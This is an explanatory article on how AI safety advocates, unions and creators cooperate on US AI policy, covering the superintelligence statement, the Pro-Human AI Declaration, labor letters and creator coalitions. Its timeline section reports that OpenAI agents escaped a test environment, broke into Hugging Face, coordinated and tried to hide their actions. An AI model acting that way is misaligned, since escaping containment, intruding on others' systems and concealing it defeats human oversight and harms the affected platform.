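# Alliances between AI safety advocates, labor unions and creative workers

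## What safety advocates, unions and creators each want from AI policy

Since 2023, three groups have pressed American lawmakers to restrict artificial intelligence for different reasons. AI safety advocates mainly worry that advanced AI could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Labor unions fear that employers will use AI to replace, monitor and manage their members. Creators, meaning actors, musicians, writers, visual artists, voice performers and the bodies that represent them, object that AI companies use their work, voices and likenesses without permission or payment. The groups overlap (the main actors' union belongs to the country's largest labor federation), and by 2026 they were signing some of the same letters. Their demands still concern different stages of an AI system: whether a company may build it, what material goes into it, and how employers and studios use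 it.

### A limit on frontier development

Safety advocates worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so legislators use a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training. SB 53, a 2025 California law, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It is a frontier safety rule, a law that requires developers of such models to assess, disclose or limit catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes mass casualties, comparable destruction or permanent loss of human control.

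Many safety advocates want more than disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released its best-known demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025 (The Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

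Superintelligence is, roughly, AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The institute's preamble to the statement refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most". A ban based on "most" would apply earlier, and neither version specifies a test or a body to administer it.

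Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures and said it was not a ban "in the usual sense". In September 2026, however, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026).

The statement does not restrict existing products. A company could comply with it fully and still train a model on pirated novels, or sell software that lets a call center lay off half its staff.

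### A say over AI at work

The unions' requests concern that sort of software. At a press conference in Sacramento on February 4, 2026, the California Labor Federation asked for limits on how managers use predictive AI, advance notice of AI-related job cuts, and curbs on workplace surveillance (CalMatters, *Union leaders have a message for Newsom*, 2026). Several union-backed AI bills had failed the year before, some because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, hinted that union members might not knock on doors for him if he ran for president in 2028.

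The older tool is collective bargaining, in which a union and an employer negotiate pay and working conditions. The AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 unions that includes most of the large American ones, lists it first among the principles in the *Introduction* to its AI agenda.

The Hollywood strikes of 2023 are the standard example of what bargaining over AI can win. The Writers Guild of America struck on May 2 and SAG-AFTRA, the union of actors and other performers, on July 14, over AI, streaming pay and other issues. The actors won provisions on consent and compensation for digital reproductions, and the writers won rules on how studios may use AI on human-written content, according to Tech Policy Press. Under the writers' contract, a studio cannot require a writer to use AI software and must disclose any AI-generated material it gives the writer. The guild did not win a ban on training AI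 with scripts, but it reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law. In May 2026, SAG-AFTRA reached a new tentative agreement with tougher AI terms without striking, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*.

A union contract binds only the employer that signs it. A studio can agree not to replicate an actor without consent, but that agreement doesn't restrict what OpenAI trains on. Unions therefore need legislation to regulate what AI developers do.

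AI companies' employees are the exception, since their employer is the developer. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* urges them to use this position. American labor law protects two or more workers who act together over workplace conditions, and the post argues that many safety questions are also workplace questions, including whistleblower protection, audits, the staffing of safety teams, and the automation of AI research, which would put the researchers out of work. Staff could also strike over a safety issue unrelated to their working conditions, but they would lose the protection against dismissal. The post treats that as a small loss because good researchers are so hard to replace. The argument does not apply to warehouse or school workers.

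Some union leaders already talk like safety advocates. When the AFL-CIO launched its agenda, Gonzalez called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". According to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said that warnings of rogue agents extinguishing humanity "are no longer the stuff of science fiction". But the agenda Gonzalez was promoting deals with workplaces, copyright, public services and elections, so her words are weak evidence that unions want a limit on frontier training.

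### Consent and pay for creators

Creators want to be asked for permission and paid at two stages, when AI is trained and when it is used to make digital replicas. Training consent is the demand that developers train AI on a work, voice or likeness only with its owner's permission. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real person's voice or likeness that can perform in that person's place.

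In September 2024 Newsom signed two California bills on replicas at the Los Angeles headquarters of SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members. AB 1836 forbids the use of a dead performer's voice or likeness in a replica without the estate's consent. AB 2602 covers contract clauses that let a producer use a replica in place of the performer's own work. Whether such a clause is enforceable depends on how specifically it describes the intended uses and on whether a lawyer or a union represented the performer. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said that no one should have to fear becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet".

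Neither law covers training, so a developer can train on films without a license and break neither, as long as nobody uses the result to copy a particular performer. The AFL-CIO has therefore also taken up consent for training, arguing that creative workers' pay, health care and pensions depend on their intellectual property rights. Novelists and illustrators, most of whom have no employer to bargain with, must rely on copyright for the protection that actors get from a union contract.

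Creators can also sell their consent. An actor who licenses her voice at a good price has got what she wanted, and the developer still builds the model. A safety advocate who wants the model not to exist gains from that sale only to the extent that the price slows the developer down.

### Liability, preemption and open weights

Most of the bills that the groups discuss together depend on a few legal terms, including developer liability, the legal duty of the company that built a model to pay for harm the model causes. The AFL-CIO wants both developer liability and liability for employers who, for example, use a biased hiring program that someone else made. Liability requires payment after harm occurs, while a court order can prevent the harm. Four advocacy groups have sued AI companies in San Francisco for creating a public nuisance and want the court to stop them from developing and releasing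 new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. No union or creators' body is among the plaintiffs.

Safety advocates, unions and creators can oppose federal preemption together without agreeing on anything else. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, threatens creators' replica laws and safety advocates' SB 53 in California, as well as the bills unions are pressing in the same legislature. In 2025 the Senate removed a provision from a budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing most of their AI laws for years. The Union Label and Service Trades Department, an arm of the AFL-CIO, welcomed the removal because states and cities keep their authority. President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December. The signers of the letter in the Economic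 Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) want federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning a minimum that states may exceed.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer cannot recall them or see how they are used. This makes it harder to enforce safety limits and harder for voice actors to find out who is copying their voices.

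### Four degrees of alliance

People use "alliance" for anything from coincidental agreement to a merged campaign, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of alliance by who has committed to what.

Groups act in parallel when they push in a similar direction without contact. The AFL-CIO published its AI agenda on October 15, 2025, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025), and the superintelligence statement followed a week later. Neither text mentions the other, and there is no public sign that either organization planned around the other's date.

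Hardin lists the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt among the first to sign the superintelligence statement. They signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit any actors' union to supporting it.

Safety groups and unions have signed each other's statements as organizations, which usually requires an internal decision. The AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild of America West and the National Association of Voice Actors signed a letter that the Economic Policy Institute published in 2026, as did Encode AI, a youth-founded AI policy group. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. The safety groups were endorsing a labor text about discrimination, surveillance and economic security at work, which does not mention extinction. The teachers' federation and SAG-AFTRA, in turn, signed the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration, according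 to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

A standing coalition shares staff or money. The nearest example is the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) funded by tech employees, unions and parents. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had about $5 million at its launch in June 2026, compared with more than $100 million for Leading the Future, the rival committee that favors light rules. However, tech employees who favor regulation are not necessarily safety advocates in the sense used here, and creators are not among the stated funders.

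Safety organizations have also hired from the labor movement and funded work with unions and creative workers. The Future of Life Institute employs a former union organizer as its Labor Outreach and Coalition Builder, according to its *Wes McEnany* biography. The institute's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, a program of up to $5 million, paid for work with labor unions, for mobilizing German and Greek trade unions, and for a summit of creatives. Its *2025 Grants* include support for film and digital content on AI safety by HITRECORD, a company that Gordon-Levitt co-founded. In these cases one side pays for outreach to another, which is a much weaker link than a jointly run budget. Labor also has other sources of funding. The Ford Foundation's *AFL-CIO Technology Institute* grant gave the federation's technology arm $250,000 in 2025.

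Irreplaceable, a campaign that started in August 2026, combines the demands in a slogan that calls for "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile article, reports that one of Irreplaceable's strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, which would give the campaign a staff link to safety advocates. But in Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, the organizers schedule bringing in labor and other movements for 2027.

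### One measure, several reasons

People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why, which is one way groups with such different aims can back the same rule. In a 1995 article, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such agreements "incompletely theorized". Judges with opposed philosophies can join in a ruling, and citizens can protect an endangered species for religious reasons, because it is useful, or because they value it for its own sake. Sunstein thought these agreements were a strength of a divided society because they let people act together without giving up their deepest commitments.

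The superintelligence statement fits the description well. In the remarks Hardin collected, Russell cites the chance of human extinction, while Gordon-Levitt complains of AI that will "groom our kids" and make "zillions of dollars serving ads". A scientific consensus that superintelligence was safe to build would answer Russell's concern but not Gordon-Levitt's. The second condition, public buy-in, lets both of them sign today and postpones the question of what happens when their reasons support different policies. Sunstein also noted the reverse case, in which people accept an abstract principle without agreeing on what it requires, and "Humans must stay in control" is such a principle.

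The economist Bruce Yandle offered a less flattering account in 1983, using the ban on Sunday liquor sales as his example. Baptists openly supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly supported it because closed stores sent customers to them. Yandle argued that such pairs help regulation last because the moral party gives politicians a respectable reason to act, while the party with money at stake supplies support and watches the details.

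In AI policy, safety advocates most obviously fit the role of the Baptists, and creators and unions that of the bootleggers, since creators would collect license fees and union members would keep their jobs. The labels fit only loosely, because unions and creators state their interest in public, and most of them would say that consent and a livelihood are moral matters too. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs Leading the Future, instead identified the bootleggers as AI executives who would profit from rules that keep competitors out.

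On Sunstein's account, an alliance is most at risk when a new case comes up that the agreed text does not decide. Yandle's account instead points to trouble in the detailed provisions, such as a licensing rule that pays rights holders but does nothing to slow frontier training.

### From the 2023 strikes to the 2026 break-in

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models. Dawn counted more than 30,000 signatures. The writers' strike began on May 2, and four weeks later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The actors walked out in July. In September 2024 Newsom signed the replica bills and vetoed SB 1047, a California frontier safety bill. The superintelligence statement came in October 2025, and the Center for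 AI Safety presented it as building on earlier letters, including its own. The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in March 2026. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which the company was supposed to have isolated from one another, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Phillips recounts that the agents cooperated and tried to hide what they had done. In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that there were about 1,200 agents and that about 700 had joined the attack. On September 15 the Future of Life Institute gathered its allies in Washington for a day-long "Pro-Human Assembly". NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) described a program with Sanders and Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, on the same stage and Gordon-Levitt among the guests. Combs (2026), in *Bernie Sanders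 and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington*, listed labor leaders among the participants.

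## Actors, musicians and writers who sign statements on AI extinction and superintelligence

Actors and songwriters can support AI safety advocates individually, without a union vote. A handful of famous ones have done so by signing short statements on extinction from AI in 2023 and on superintelligence in 2025. Between those years, tens of thousands of creators signed a separate statement on the unlicensed use of their work to train AI.

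### What they signed

Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no policy, so people who would disagree about specific legislation could sign it together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. Most signatories are professors and AI researchers, but the list also includes the musician Grimes, the actor and director Ramy Youssef, and a few authors such as Brian Christian, who wrote a book on AI alignment. The center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

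In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further than the extinction statement and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public agreed to lift it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi places this text between the extinction statement, which only names a priority, and the institute's pause letter of March 2023. Altman and Amodei did not sign this time, but according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*, the institute quoted their past warnings on the statement's page.

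Hardin names the musician will.i.am among the signatories, along with Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also lists Grimes, the singer Kate Bush and the actor Natasha Lyonne. A PC Gamer reporter found will.i.am and Grimes on the official list, so Grimes signed both the 2023 and the 2025 statements. TheWrap also names Daniel Kwan, co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, but neither of the institute's announcements mentions him. Kwan, Lyonne and Gordon-Levitt later helped found the Creators Coalition on AI.

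The statement on AI training was published on October 22, 2024, exactly a year before the one on superintelligence. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former executive of the image-generator company Stability AI, wrote it, according to Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI*. In one sentence, the signatories call unlicensed training "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of the people whose works are used and say it "must not be permitted". Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, Thom Yorke of Radiohead, the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the actors Julianne Moore and Kevin Bacon were among the first to sign (Fortune, 2024).

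About 11,500 people signed at the launch, and the count had passed 36,000 by mid-December, according to *Kate Bush joins campaign against AI being used without artists' permission* (Mouriquand, 2024). Publishers Weekly later reported nearly 50,000. Newton-Rex objected in particular to a rule the British government was considering, which would let AI companies train on any work unless its owner opted out. In remarks reprinted by The Art Newspaper (2024), he said that he had run opt-out schemes for AI companies and that most people entitled to opt out never noticed they could.

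At least two famous creators signed both the training statement and the superintelligence statement. The Guardian's *Kate Bush joins campaign against AI using artists' work without permission* (2024) lists Bush and Fry as signatories of the first, and the institute's newsletter lists them as signatories of the second a year later. A person can consistently want licensing for existing models and a prohibition on superintelligence. But two names are weak evidence that creators who resent unlicensed training go on to worry about superintelligence.

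Other signatories show how loosely the two concerns are connected. When Grimes signed the extinction statement, she had been encouraging other musicians to make AI songs with her voice and had set up a platform for it, Uproxx reported. She gave that permission herself, so her position is compatible with training consent, but her concern about extinction plainly did not grow out of a grievance about AI music. Emad Mostaque signed the extinction statement while he was chief executive of Stability AI, an image-generator company and Newton-Rex's former employer, and later signed the superintelligence statement too.

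Creators' later demands have stayed close to Newton-Rex's. In January 2026, hundreds of American creators backed "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a declaration organized by the Human Artistry Campaign. They want AI companies to obtain licenses and point out that some already do, according to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026).

### The reasons they gave

Gordon-Levitt's note is about children and advertising and does not mention extinction. In a video quoted by TheWrap, he explains his position at more length, asking why companies insist on "one big product that does everything" instead of building one tool to cure diseases and another for national security. He answers that the big product makes more money, and adds that it will make truth harder to tell from falsehood, weaken democracy and help authoritarians. A month earlier, he had made a video essay for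 the *New York Times* attacking Meta's chatbots for the "synthetic intimacy" they offer to minors.

Most of this describes products that were already on sale in 2025, which the statement doesn't cover. Gordon-Levitt connects them to the statement by saying that by "superintelligence" the companies mean the all-purpose imitation of a person. If he is right about the word, the prohibition he signed covers ordinary chatbots. In the same video, he also asks developers to prove superintelligence safe before they build it, so he does take account of the danger that worries Stuart Russell, though it isn't what makes him angry. The institute also funds his company, HITRECORD.

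Fry's reason is loss of control. In the remarks Hardin collected, he calls superintelligence "a frontier too far" that would by definition produce "a power that we could neither understand nor control". "By definition" is too strong, because although a system that outperforms people at nearly everything may be very hard to control, whether anyone can control it is a research question, which the statement's first condition leaves to scientists. Yuval Noah Harari, the historian and bestselling author, fears for institutions and expects superintelligence to "break the very operating system of human civilization".

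Gordon-Levitt, Fry and Harari all argue that people can have the benefits of AI without superintelligence. Gordon-Levitt and Harari say explicitly that more limited tools would deliver them. The institute's staff make the same argument in the release, so the signatories may have picked it up from the organizer. It is an odd argument for a musician to rely on, because a song generator is a limited and controllable tool. If society should build such tools freely and stop only at superintelligence, the products that compete with musicians today would be allowed.

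None of the creators Hardin quotes mentions unlicensed training, but the institute's introduction to the statement does include economic worries. Its list of concerns begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ends with extinction. A screenwriter who thinks extinction is science fiction can find another reason to sign in that list, whereas the 2023 sentence gave only extinction as a concern.

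### Whether famous signatures help

The argument for recruiting celebrities is that famous names bring press coverage, the coverage reaches people who do not listen to scientists, and some of those people come to support the prohibition. The institute has a strong motive to believe this argument. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told TIME that the only thing likely to stop the companies is a "widespread realization among society at all its levels" that people do not want what the companies are building.

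Famous names shaped the coverage in 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) puts a prince ahead of a Nobel laureate in its headline, and The Independent's *The celebrities calling for a ban on AI superintelligence* identifies the signatories only by their fame. But the 2023 statement made international news with hardly any celebrities. The news then, as in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, was that executives were warning the public about their own product, which is a better story than an actor's opinion. After Altman and Amodei declined to sign, the institute needed another story and used famous signatories to provide it.

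It is less clear how much of that was due to the creators. Bloomberg's opening sentence names Prince Harry, Meghan, Steve Bannon and Hinton, but no working actor or musician. Meghan used to act, but the institute presents her as a digital safety advocate. Pairing Bannon with almost anyone else on the list was also newsworthy in itself.

Creators more plausibly widened the audience. TheWrap, which covers the film business, ran a separate article on Gordon-Levitt's signature. PC Gamer is for video game players, and Uproxx, which reported on Grimes in 2023, is a pop culture site. Their readers are not the usual audience for a professor's warning. Still, an article in a film publication shows only that the message was available there, and some of its readers will have seen the same news elsewhere that day.

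In *When Celebrities Speak* (2019), the economists Vivi Alatas, Arun Chandrasekhar, Markus Mobius and colleagues studied how celebrities can help another cause, vaccination. They persuaded 46 Indonesian celebrities and organizations to let the researchers post pro-vaccination messages from their Twitter accounts at random times. Users liked and shared a message far more often when they could see that a celebrity had written it. They shared it less when it cited a source, which is awkward for AI safety advocates who want the public to listen to scientists. The researchers found only suggestive evidence that the campaign changed beliefs about vaccines, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that celebrities can spread a message than that they can persuade people.

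An endorsement can also win votes. *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore, 2013) estimated that Oprah Winfrey's support brought Barack Obama about a million extra votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. It measured her local following by sales of her magazine and the books she recommended. Winfrey had spent two decades building a relationship with her audience, and her followers only had to choose between candidates of the same party on a fixed day. Someone who reads that Kate Bush opposes superintelligence has no such choice to make, so the result probably overstates what Bush's signature could do.

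The number of signatures on the superintelligence statement gives a rough picture of what the coverage achieved. The statement had about 1,500 signatures when TheWrap wrote its article, passed 15,000 on the first day, and had almost 65,000 around the end of October, according to the newsletter. By July 2026 the count had reached only 71,390, and the Future of Life Institute credits 5,000 of those to a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Nearly everyone who signed did so within about ten days, while the story was fresh, and roughly 6,000 followed in the next nine months. That pattern fits people who already agreed with the statement and signed when they heard about it. If the celebrities had been steadily persuading new people, the count should have kept climbing.

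Changing people's minds may matter less than the chain of reasoning implies, since the institute's own poll, published the same day, had already found majority support for waiting until superintelligence is safe. Both organizers said they wanted instead to create common knowledge, where people hold a view and also know that others hold it. A member of Congress who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of sounding like a crank, then speak up once admirals and pop stars have voiced the same worry. A signatory as famous as Prince Harry helps because people can assume that everyone else has heard of him. This explanation of what celebrity signatures do is more plausible than mass persuasion, but harder to test.

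Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, thought the statement was counterproductive. As thezvi recounts, Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it would take a global organization with essentially unchecked power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people may state a goal first and work out a plan afterwards. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared it to child labor, which campaigners wanted to ban before anyone had settled the definition of "child" or "labor". Ball answered that child labor laws are far easier to carry out. Whatever the policy's merits, Ball has a point about celebrities. An actor risks little by signing a text that leaves out enforcement, and legislators cannot tell from the signature whether the actor would defend a bill that spelled it out. The performers who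 signed the Artists for Safe AI letter in 2024 told legislators more, because they were endorsing a particular bill.

A simpler objection, and a correct one, is that fame adds no evidence about the risk. Fry knows no more than his audience about whether engineers can control a superintelligent system, so his signature should not make a reader think extinction is more likely. The objection applies equally to Grimes and Youssef in 2023. It does not apply to the statement's second condition, public buy-in, because no one needs expertise to refuse consent. But a few stars are a poor sample of the public, and a survey measures consent better.

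The objection has much less force against the training statement, because a musician's profession is a reason to listen to her about musicians' incomes, while safety advocates gain only her fame when she signs a statement on superintelligence. Ishiguro and Yorke make their living from the works in question, and an illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator can describe that loss firsthand. Creators also had figures, such as a forecast, cited by Mouriquand, that AI could cost music creators up to €10 billion by 2028. The forecast comes from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, which has a stake in the number because its members collect royalties.

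## Declarations and coalitions signed by whole organisations

Signing a statement is harder for a union than for an actor, because union officers answer to members who may disagree. In 2026, two American unions signed a declaration that includes a prohibition on superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute signed a letter about workers' rights. Filmmakers had set up their own coalition in December 2025, and its program overlaps only slightly with either text.

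### How the Pro-Human AI Declaration came about

In January 2026, about 90 people met in a New Orleans Marriott at the invitation of Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Nguyen (2026) reports in The Verge article *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. (She puts the meeting in early January, but the declaration is dated January 26-28.) They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it. The institute's event page lists people from a wide range of organisations, including the Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, PauseAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the labor federation's technology arm.

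The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because the companies' size and money had made their interests dominant at other conferences. In 2017, by contrast, the institute gathered researchers and executives at Asilomar in California, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were among those who endorsed the resulting 23 principles. Those executives could have carried out the principles themselves, since they ran or would soon run the laboratories, while the people in New Orleans could only press others to act. Not every signatory in New Orleans was independent of the AI companies, since the American Federation of Teachers takes their money for a teacher-training academy.

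Randi Weingarten, the federation's president, could not attend but helped to draft the text. She told Nguyen that she had talked a lot with Tegmark over the preceding months, and that her union's guardrails for AI in schools turned out to resemble the institute's views. She joined because, although the teachers could push for child safety on their own, lawmakers would worry more about several unions acting together with churches and a few conservatives. This tactic requires the partners to have a common goal, but teachers don't have to share the institute's fear of extinction.

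According to Nguyen, even the least popular position in the declaration won approval from 94 percent of the attendees, though neither she nor the institute mentions a share that a principle had to reach. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, since Tegmark chose whom to invite, and people who think the fear of AI is overblown had little reason to come. Participants may also have had little left to decide. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, describes several earlier drafting workshops and says the coalition ratified the text in New Orleans. The event page carries the principles almost exactly as published, apart from some repeats. (It lists one, on honesty about capabilities, under two themes, which may be why TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* counts 34 principles when the final text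 has 33.) If participants received that version beforehand, they changed almost nothing, although the institute could have updated the page afterwards.

### The principles on superintelligence, jobs, creators and liability

The Future of Life Institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on March 4, 2026. Under the heading "No Superintelligence Race", the declaration states that development of superintelligence "should be prohibited", with the same two conditions for lifting the ban as in the statement of October 2025. Another principle prohibits AI systems that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction", with no provision for lifting the ban. This principle may be more demanding in practice, because a developer could break it with a system well short of superintelligence.

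Two principles directly concern jobs. One is that the "benefits and economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly." The other is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". A trade unionist can read the second principle as a right to bargain over automation, and a conservative as a matter for Congress or the states. The declaration contains none of the specific measures that the California Labor Federation asked for a month before its release, such as advance notice of AI-related job cuts and curbs on workplace surveillance.

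The declaration offers creators less than it offers workers. The word "creators" appears only once, in a preamble that warns of "humans replaced as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions". The institute signed the preamble itself, and the signatories endorse only the principles that follow it. None of the principles mentions copyright, licensing or payment for training. The closest is a right to have one's personal data deleted from "AI training sets". A voice actor could argue that a recording of her voice is personal data, but a novelist could hardly argue that about a novel. Even the actor could only withdraw her recording after it had been included, whereas training consent requires the developer to ask first. Ed Newton-Rex, who wrote the 2024 statement against unlicensed training and objects to opt-outs, still endorsed the declaration.

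The declaration is most precise about liability. It calls for developers and deployers to be liable for "defects, misrepresentation of capabilities, and inadequate safety controls", with time limits that allow for harms that emerge late. Copyright infringement is not among the listed grounds. Executives would face criminal penalties if they were responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems "causing catastrophic harm". Because deployers are included, an employer could not blame its software for a discriminatory hiring decision. The AFL-CIO also wants this.

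The principles bind the signatories very loosely, because signing means agreeing only "with the spirit of" them. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology-reform group, used this latitude to attach a note to its signature saying that some of the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before they become policy.

### Who signed

As of April 2026, the Future of Life Institute's list of organizations included two national unions, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA. It also included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, but not the AFL-CIO itself. The Verge first reported that the federation had signed, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, and later corrected the article to say that the Tech Institute is a separate entity.

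The AFL-CIO and its Tech Institute are understandably confused because they are closely linked. The AFL-CIO's press release launching its own AI agenda quoted the institute's interim director in support. But the difference matters because the AFL-CIO's member unions have conflicting interests in AI, and a signature from the institute does not show that those unions have agreed to anything. The federation signed the Economic Policy Institute's letter to Congress under its own name, and the Tech Institute signed separately.

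Nguyen also names a "Screen Writers Guild" among the signatories, but no American union has had that name for decades, and the official list contains no writers' guild. She probably meant SAG-AFTRA, which is missing from her list and whose name begins with the initials of the old Screen Actors Guild.

SAG-AFTRA's support seems to go beyond a decision at headquarters. Its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, signed as an individual, as did at least five members of its Los Angeles local board and the former co-chair of the local's new technology committee. The Professional Audiobook Narrators Association also signed.

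The number of organizations is a poor measure of the coalition's breadth, because the institute accepted entries from a travel website, a river club and several one-person businesses, and listed some organizations twice. The absences are more informative, as no union of construction, warehouse, health or office workers appears on the April list. In September, the home page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* still showed the logos of the teachers, the actors and the Tech Institute, so none of them had visibly withdrawn after six months of association with Steve Bannon. The page had added other logos by then, including that of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but none from another union.

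Only two of the AFL-CIO's 63 unions signed. Their signatures are still better evidence than any speech that some organized workers will support a limit on frontier development, because the text they signed includes a prohibition on superintelligence. The signatures don't show how much weight either union gives that principle compared with the ones on children or liability.

### A letter about workers, with a late signatory from AI safety

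The reverse also happened when the Future of Life Institute, a safety organization, endorsed a labor letter. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, led the letter with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two advocacy groups, We Build Progress and Workshop. Forty organizations signed it before it went to Congress. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America added their names on May 7, 2026.

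The signatories ask Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation. They praise existing bills on civil rights, workplace surveillance and better labor market data, without naming them. They want a new House Democratic commission on AI to give priority to members who know about labor protections, and they want states to stay free to go further than federal law. They do not ask for a limit on layoffs or mention catastrophic risk, superintelligence or the training of frontier models. Their letter cites polling on support for "AI safety measures" only to show that voters of both parties want rules.

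The Future of Life Institute signed the letter after Congress had received it, which is among the weakest forms of endorsement. Its signature could not have affected the wording or how members of Congress first received the letter. Two other groups that lobby for frontier safety rules, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed before the letter was sent, so the Institute was not the only link between the two camps.

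Most of the unions that signed the letter did not sign the declaration. The letter's signatories include the AFL-CIO itself, the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America, the United Food and Commercial Workers, and AFSCME, which represents government employees. The Writers Guild of America West also signed only the letter, while SAG-AFTRA signed only the declaration. The American Federation of Teachers is the only union that signed both. Much of the apparent overlap between organized labor and AI safety in these two documents therefore consists of the teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute.

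Each side signed the other's text instead of negotiating a joint one, so nobody had to give up a demand, but the partners also never had to agree on which demand comes first. If a bill protected workers from surveillance but preempted state safety rules for frontier AI, a legislator could not tell from either document whether the alliance would accept it, though the letter's signatories do want states to keep their authority.

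### The Creators Coalition on AI

Daniel Kwan, Natasha Lyonne and Gordon-Levitt launched the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025 with other people from film and technology. Its program has four pillars:

- transparency, consent and compensation for the use of creative work and data
- job protection and plans for workers whose jobs change
- guardrails against misuse and deepfakes
- safeguarding humanity in the creative process

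The founders said they were not rejecting AI altogether and wanted the industry to agree on responsible ways to use it. Unlike a union, their coalition includes directors and producers, who hire people and choose which software a production uses, alongside actors and writers. It can therefore set norms for both groups, but it cannot bargain with a studio on behalf of its supporters or call a strike.

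None of the pillars covers catastrophic risk. The fourth concerns the role of humans in making art, not their survival. A company could follow all the pillars and still train a more capable model on licensed material.

The coalition is linked to AI safety through its founders, who include Randima Fernando, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank. The Center for Humane Technology began as a critic of social media and now also campaigns on AI. It signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration as an organization, while Nakagawa and Gordon-Levitt endorsed it as individuals. Gordon-Levitt also connects the coalition more directly with the Future of Life Institute, through the institute's funding for his company. These ties make it easy for the groups to talk, but the coalition's program does not include the Future of Life Institute's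 main concern.

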